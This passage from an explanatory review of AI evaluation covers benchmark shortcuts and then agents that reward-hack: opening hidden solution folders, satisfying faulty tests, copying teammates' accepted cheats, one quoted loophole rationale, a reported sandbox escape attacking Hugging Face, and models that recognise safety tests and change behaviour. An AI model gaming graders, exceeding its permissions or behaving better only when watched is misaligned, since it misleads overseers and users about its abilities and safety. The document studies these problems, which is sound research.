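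That figure includes what the models would get by guessing. On MicroVQA, a test about microscope images with five options, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 43.8% without, so it kept 71% of its score. Guessing gives 20%, and subtracting that from both scores lowers the share it kept to about 57%.

Asadi and colleagues gave models a separate set of 200 questions without images, and the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Some named a diagnosis from an X-ray that did not exist. Their reasoning looked much like their reasoning about real images, so a reasoning trace cannot confirm that a model used an image.

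GPT-5.1 also did worse when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger told models in their choices-only study that the question was missing, so the models' scores may understate how well they can answer from the options alone.

Asadi and colleagues also repeated the 2018 experiment almost exactly. They trained a small text-only model (3 billion parameters) on about 573,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On unseen questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading image model they compared it with, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. The radiologists had not studied half a million of the benchmark's questions, and the other models probably had not either. The comparison shows how well the answers can be predicted from the wording of the questions, but it is weak evidence of how well anyone reads X-rays.

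As a remedy, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. About a quarter of each benchmark remained. GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA then fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below chance. This filtering also removes questions that a model guessed correctly by luck, and, like Adversarial NLI, it selects questions that the tested models got wrong. The researchers warn against treating the new scores as absolute measures.

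### Training on the test set to find cues

Testing a model without images shows what it can already answer, but not what a model could learn from patterns in the benchmark. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose that designers look for such patterns before they release a benchmark. To check a benchmark, they split the test set into five parts, train a text-only model on the questions and answers in four of them, and test it on the fifth. They repeat this until they have used every part for testing.

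They used Qwen2-7B, a text-only model from 2024:

| Benchmark | Before training | After training on the other parts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (space and distance in videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench (objects in images) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar (chosen to require images) | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME (general video) | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU (college subjects) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

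Many of the questions in VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, the two benchmarks with the largest gains, come from templates, and the cues are easy to see. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer 2. Among CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, 64 mention books, and books are the right answer in 60 of them.

MMMU has few such patterns, but GPT-4o still answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the images. Brown and colleagues attribute this mostly to the model's prior knowledge. Balancing the answers would not fix that, so the designers would have to write questions that nobody could answer without seeing the image. As with any partial-input baseline, a low score doesn't prove that a benchmark is sound.

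Models can learn these patterns without training on the test itself. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions made from VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and 18.8 points without them, so most of the apparent progress in spatial understanding did not require the videos.

They then removed 54% of VSI-Bench's questions, using hand-written filters for each question type. The trained model's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it, so the difference between the two grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the difference at 12.4, so the increase came from the filters' choice of questions. The filters also changed the content of the test, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones.

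### True and false answers that differ in wording

TruthfulQA asks questions that many people answer with a popular misconception. Several evaluation suites include it, and one, OpenCompass, counts it as a measure of safety. People may take a high score as evidence that a model will not mislead them, so a cue to the correct answer matters more in this dataset than in a science quiz.

In 2025 Turner and Kurzeja reported that a simple decision tree got almost 80% on the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA without reading the questions. The benchmark's makers responded with a version that pairs one true answer with one false one. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) tested the new version's 790 pairs with a classifier that used only six features of each answer: the number of negations, whether it began with a negation, the rate of hedging words, its length,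 the average length of its words and how often it repeated words. The classifier correctly labelled 68.9% of the answers as true or false, and 62.5% without the count of negations.

They ran the same check on other datasets and measured the results by AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

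| Dataset | AUC from the six features |
|---|---|
| HaluEval QA (invented answers) | 0.973 |
| MedHallu (invented medical answers) | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI | 0.641 |
| SNLI | 0.591 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 0.509 |

In HaluEval QA, the false answers average 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3. A program that flagged every long answer as false would appear to detect false answers very well, but it would miss the short ones.

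PIQA shows how different the two kinds of cue can be. By this measure, its wording contains almost no clues to the answers, yet Raman and colleagues found that nearly all reasoning models answered more than 80% of its questions correctly when given only the two options. The models probably used background knowledge to pick the method that would work.

TruthfulQA's result also shows a weakness in the BenchMarker check. Models could answer 83% of TruthfulQA without the questions, but Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues counted only 6% as having shortcuts after setting aside the items whose question the models had guessed correctly. Suppose one option is that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis and the other is that nothing in particular happens. Anyone can guess the question, so the check would not count the item as having a shortcut, even though a model could have chosen the second option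 because it contains a negative word.

The negative wording is partly legitimate, as Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge, because the honest reply to a misconception is often a denial. To see whether the cue could mislead a model, they wrote 131 new pairs in which the false answers had the negations, hedging and length typical of true ones. They trained classifiers on the internal representations of several language models, using either all of TruthfulQA or 476 pairs chosen to weaken the cue. With Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy on the new pairs was 26.7% after training on the full set and 45.0% after training on the selected pairs. With SmolLM2 1.7B, the figures were 42.7% and 63.4%. On 131 pairs with natural wording, the choice of training set made no clear difference for either model.

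These classifiers were trained on TruthfulQA, so they had more opportunity to learn the cue than a chatbot that only answers the questions. When Namjoo and colleagues scored 14 open models on the 476 selected pairs, the ranking stayed close to the original, with a correlation of 0.915. Random selections of the same size averaged 0.961, and 8% of them fell below 0.915. This gives little sign that the cue determined which models looked most truthful. The cue would matter more if a developer trained a model on such pairs and reported the higher score as progress on honesty, because the model might only have learned to deny things more often.

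## Agents that cheat on tasks and models that recognise tests

Many AI systems in 2026 work as agents, which take many steps towards a goal, such as opening files, running commands and writing programs. Another program often checks the result. An agent can sometimes pass the check without doing the task, for example by copying the answer key. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. It inflates scores, as annotation artifacts did, but it is weaker evidence of what a model cannot do, because some ways of cheating take considerable skill.

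### Coding tasks with the answers in reach

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, used 89 practical coding tasks and put each task's reference solution and grading tests in a folder that the agent could open. Software logged every access to these files, so nobody had to judge from a transcript whether an agent had cheated. They ran five agents on every task with five different prompts, about 2,225 runs in all. These are the shares of runs in which two of the agents opened the files:

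| Instruction added to the task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 47.7% |
| Avoid any weakness that allows an unintended solution | 15.9% | 59.8% |
| Do not read this folder | 0.0% | 16.3% |

The other three agents, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, also cheated less as the instructions became more specific. Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition, since a designer can't list weaknesses that nobody has found yet. Gemini's higher rate under that warning could be chance, because each condition had fewer than 90 runs.

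The rates without any instruction are hard to interpret, because a note in the folder said that it held the benchmark's solutions and tests but did not forbid reading them. Many programmers would also read tests they found in a project. On one task, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. GLM 5.2's behaviour was harder to excuse when the prompt told it not to read the folder's contents. It had run the solution script and reasoned that "The instruction says don't read content, not don't run."

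With the general warning, half of the first violations came in the first quarter of a run, so agents often opened the files before they could have exhausted the honest approaches. But they also cheated more on tasks that took models longer to solve.

### A test that correct code fails

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault. Like a challenge set, this design distinguishes solving the problem from just satisfying the tests, which give the same result on ordinary items.

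When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A line in the prompt saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted also made a large difference. Agents in teams cheated in 33% of cases in the first round, before there was anything in the record to copy, and Vaid traced this to that line. When he gave the line to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated.

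The agents may have taken the label "accepted" as permission, or they may have copied the cheat because the record showed that it worked. Vaid found evidence for both explanations. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so the label mattered, but most agents still copied the cheat.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. Vaid considered whether the model had found the cheat too difficult, but the model reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. For the other models, the cheating rate depended on what the agent had read, and could be 7% or 94% with the same weights.

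### Gray Swan's comparison of twenty models

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
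|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences near the top could be due to chance, but the difference between 1% and 60% is far too large for that. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but says it pays for the public ones itself.

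Its broad definition of cheating covers tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a large file that another team was using. This is harmful, but it may come from carelessness rather than an attempt to fool a grader.

Other tests can rank the same models differently. Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on two earlier cheating benchmarks. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions, the models cheated on 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks. On EvilGenie they cheated on at most 2%. Of the four, GLM 5.2 cheated most often on the open-folder tasks and least often on ImpossibleBench. A single cheating rate therefore describes a model's behaviour in one kind of situation, and construct validity is a question for tests of cheating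 too.

### How this differs from BERT's shortcuts

BERT learned its shortcuts during training, before it was tested, whereas an agent can discover a weakness that is new to it while working on a task and then plan how to exploit it.

An agent that cheats may also explain what it is doing. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman found that the reasoning in 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit rationale, often one that presented the cheat as legitimate problem-solving. BERT produced only a label, so researchers had to infer its rule from its errors. Written reasoning is easier to inspect, but the experiments with hints showed that models often leave out what influenced them.

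Training can still make a model more likely to cheat. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. The eight settings included a sales job in which an agent could meet its quota only by recording invalid sales. In each pair, the later model cheated more than the earlier one, by 32% to 170%. The increase averaged 301% on coding tasks and 43% on the others.

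Many of the training tasks for these models involved mathematics and code, so the models may have learned to exploit graders there and carried the habit over to other tasks. BERT also learned its shortcut in training, but this habit seems much more general. Looking for a weakness in the grader can work on any kind of task, while a rule about the word "not" helps only on datasets where that word predicts the label.

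A simpler explanation for part of the increase is that some earlier models could not get far enough in the more complicated settings to have a chance to cheat. *Countdown-Code* (2026) makes the same point about coding tests. A model that fails every visible test has a cheating rate of zero, but that isn't evidence that it would avoid cheating if it had the chance. The paper therefore excludes such failures when it calculates the rate.

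### What cheating shows about ability

Cheating can greatly exaggerate how many tasks a model has solved. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With the ordinary prompt, they passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so

$$\frac{41.5 - 26.1}{41.5} \approx 37\%$$

of the passes involved cheating. Many of the cheats consisted of searching the internet for a published solution, which takes little skill.

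The 26.1% does not measure what the models could do if they had no way to cheat, because a model that looks up an answer may have been able to work it out. To find out whether it could, researchers have to close the loophole and run the task again. When Thaman did so, the rate of cheating fell by 5.7 percentage points, or 88%, and the success rate did not fall, so the agents could apparently do the tasks without cheating. But judging by these figures, they had cheated in only about 6.5% of runs to begin with, so the experiment is weak evidence about models that cheat half the time.

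Sometimes the ability really is missing. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks with both visible and hidden tests. All the leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and smaller models had larger gaps. The gap grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the program. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs. But most programs also contain honest mistakes, and a gap between visible and hidden test results doesn't show whether these or cheating caused it.

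Cheating on a test can require the skill that the test is meant to measure. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Their scores would have been invalid, but that would not show that the agents were bad at hacking.

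### Whether models recognise tests

Safety evaluations often put a model in an invented situation to see whether it will misbehave. If the model recognises the test, it may behave better than it would with real users, or worse if it infers that its actions will have no consequences.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell evaluations from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether someone needed the answer or was only scoring it. A transcript's score is the share of questions on which the model chose "evaluation". These scores are used to calculate an AUROC, the same measure as the AUC that Namjoo and colleagues used, on which guessing gives 0.5.

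The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of the three closed developers scored higher than its predecessors. Because the models were asked directly, Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on what a model would notice by itself, provided that it answers honestly.

This measurement can also have artifacts. About 76% of the evaluation transcripts were chats, compared with 56% of the real ones, and the rest were longer sessions with tools. Labelling every chat a test would therefore give an AUROC of about 0.60. That is well below 0.89, but other differences in format could add to it. For example, Li and colleagues found that every judge, whichever company made it, rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use.

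Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested whether models rely on format to tell tests from real requests. On ordinary transcripts, the best of 37 open models scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. When both tests and real requests could look like either a benchmark or casual conversation, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.644 to 0.491, which is no better than guessing, and the best model scored only 0.622. Several models had been detecting the format of benchmarks, much as a hypothesis-only classifier detects the habits of crowd workers. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* reports a similar problem with attempts to find test recognition in a model's internal activity.

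The open models were smaller than those at the top of Li and colleagues' list, so the newest models may do better on matched formats. But a model that becomes more careful whenever a prompt looks like a benchmark will get a misleading safety score, even if it is responding only to a crude cue such as the prompt's format.

### Whether their behaviour changes

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests, either unchanged or with an added remark about the situation. The models complied with 18.0% of the unchanged requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. Any reminder that their answer mattered may have made them more cautious. Across models, skill at recognising tests was only weakly related to most measures of behaviour.

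Changing a model's internal activity gives more direct evidence. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes a method for locating the activity associated with test recognition, then strengthening or weakening it to see how the model's behaviour on safety tasks changes. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* discusses such an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers weakened features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then misbehaved more and was less likely to mention being tested. This suggests that recognising tests had been improving its behaviour, although weakening a model's suspicion of odd requests might also make it less careful for reasons unrelated to test recognition.

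Models differ widely in how often they recognise a scenario as a test and adjust their answers. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that in tests by Neo Research, Kimi K2.6 did so in 60% of cases, GLM 5.1 in 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 17%. The researchers attributed DeepSeek's low figure to weaker reasoning, so here too a model may look trustworthy because it is less capable.

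*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment, a judgment of whether a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions, because the model appeared to recognise the test.

### Where the Clever Hans comparison breaks down

Agents resemble Hans more than BERT did in one respect, because an agent may get its answer from the examiner's files during the test. Pfungst's remedy was to keep the answer from the questioner, and benchmark designers can similarly keep the solutions where the agent cannot reach them.

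Unlike Hans, the models that Kouremetis audited still solved a quarter of their tasks honestly. There is also no sign that Hans knew he was avoiding arithmetic, whereas GLM 5.2 wrote down the rule against reading the files and then looked for a loophole, which requires at least some understanding of the rule.

The comparison with Hans is weaker still for models that recognise tests. Hans's cue gave him the answer, but recognising a test doesn't tell a model what to do. The model must already be able to predict, at least roughly, which behaviour the examiner would approve of. A good safety score can then show that the model is able to identify the approved behaviour without showing that it will behave that way outside tests.

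### Two ways to read the results

The arguments Raji, Bender and other critics made in 2021 and 2022 predate most of these experiments but support a sceptical reading. If a third of the passes on a benchmark involve cheating, a company that reports the pass rate claims more than it has shown. Kouremetis gives the example of Anthropic, which called the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench "saturated" without auditing the runs for cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute also warns in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that a model may seem to have a capability when it has only exploited the task.

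Safety researchers tend to focus first on how skilled the agents are. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, stresses that agents reason explicitly about fooling the grader and sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat, even when they mention those instructions. The essay *Your AIs don't do what you want* argues that training selects for scoring well with graders, which is only a stand-in for doing what the user asked. On this view, a more capable agent is more worrying because it can find weaknesses that its designers missed.

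The UK tests give some support to the concern about goals, but not the idea that cheating automatically increases with ability. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates from 475 runs per model on cybersecurity tasks, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for the newer GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. CyberScoop reports that the institute found no relation between capability and cheating, and that its researchers blamed training methods. When users challenged the models about breaking the rules, they called it wrong less than half the time.

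Both readings can be right about the same run. An agent that copies a solution has not earned its score, and it has done something its user didn't want. But the two readings lead to different follow-up experiments. A buyer who wants to know whether an agent can do the work should remove the opportunity to cheat and see how many tasks it still completes. Someone who worries about the agent's goals should leave the opportunity in place on tasks the agent can already do honestly, and see whether it cheats anyway.
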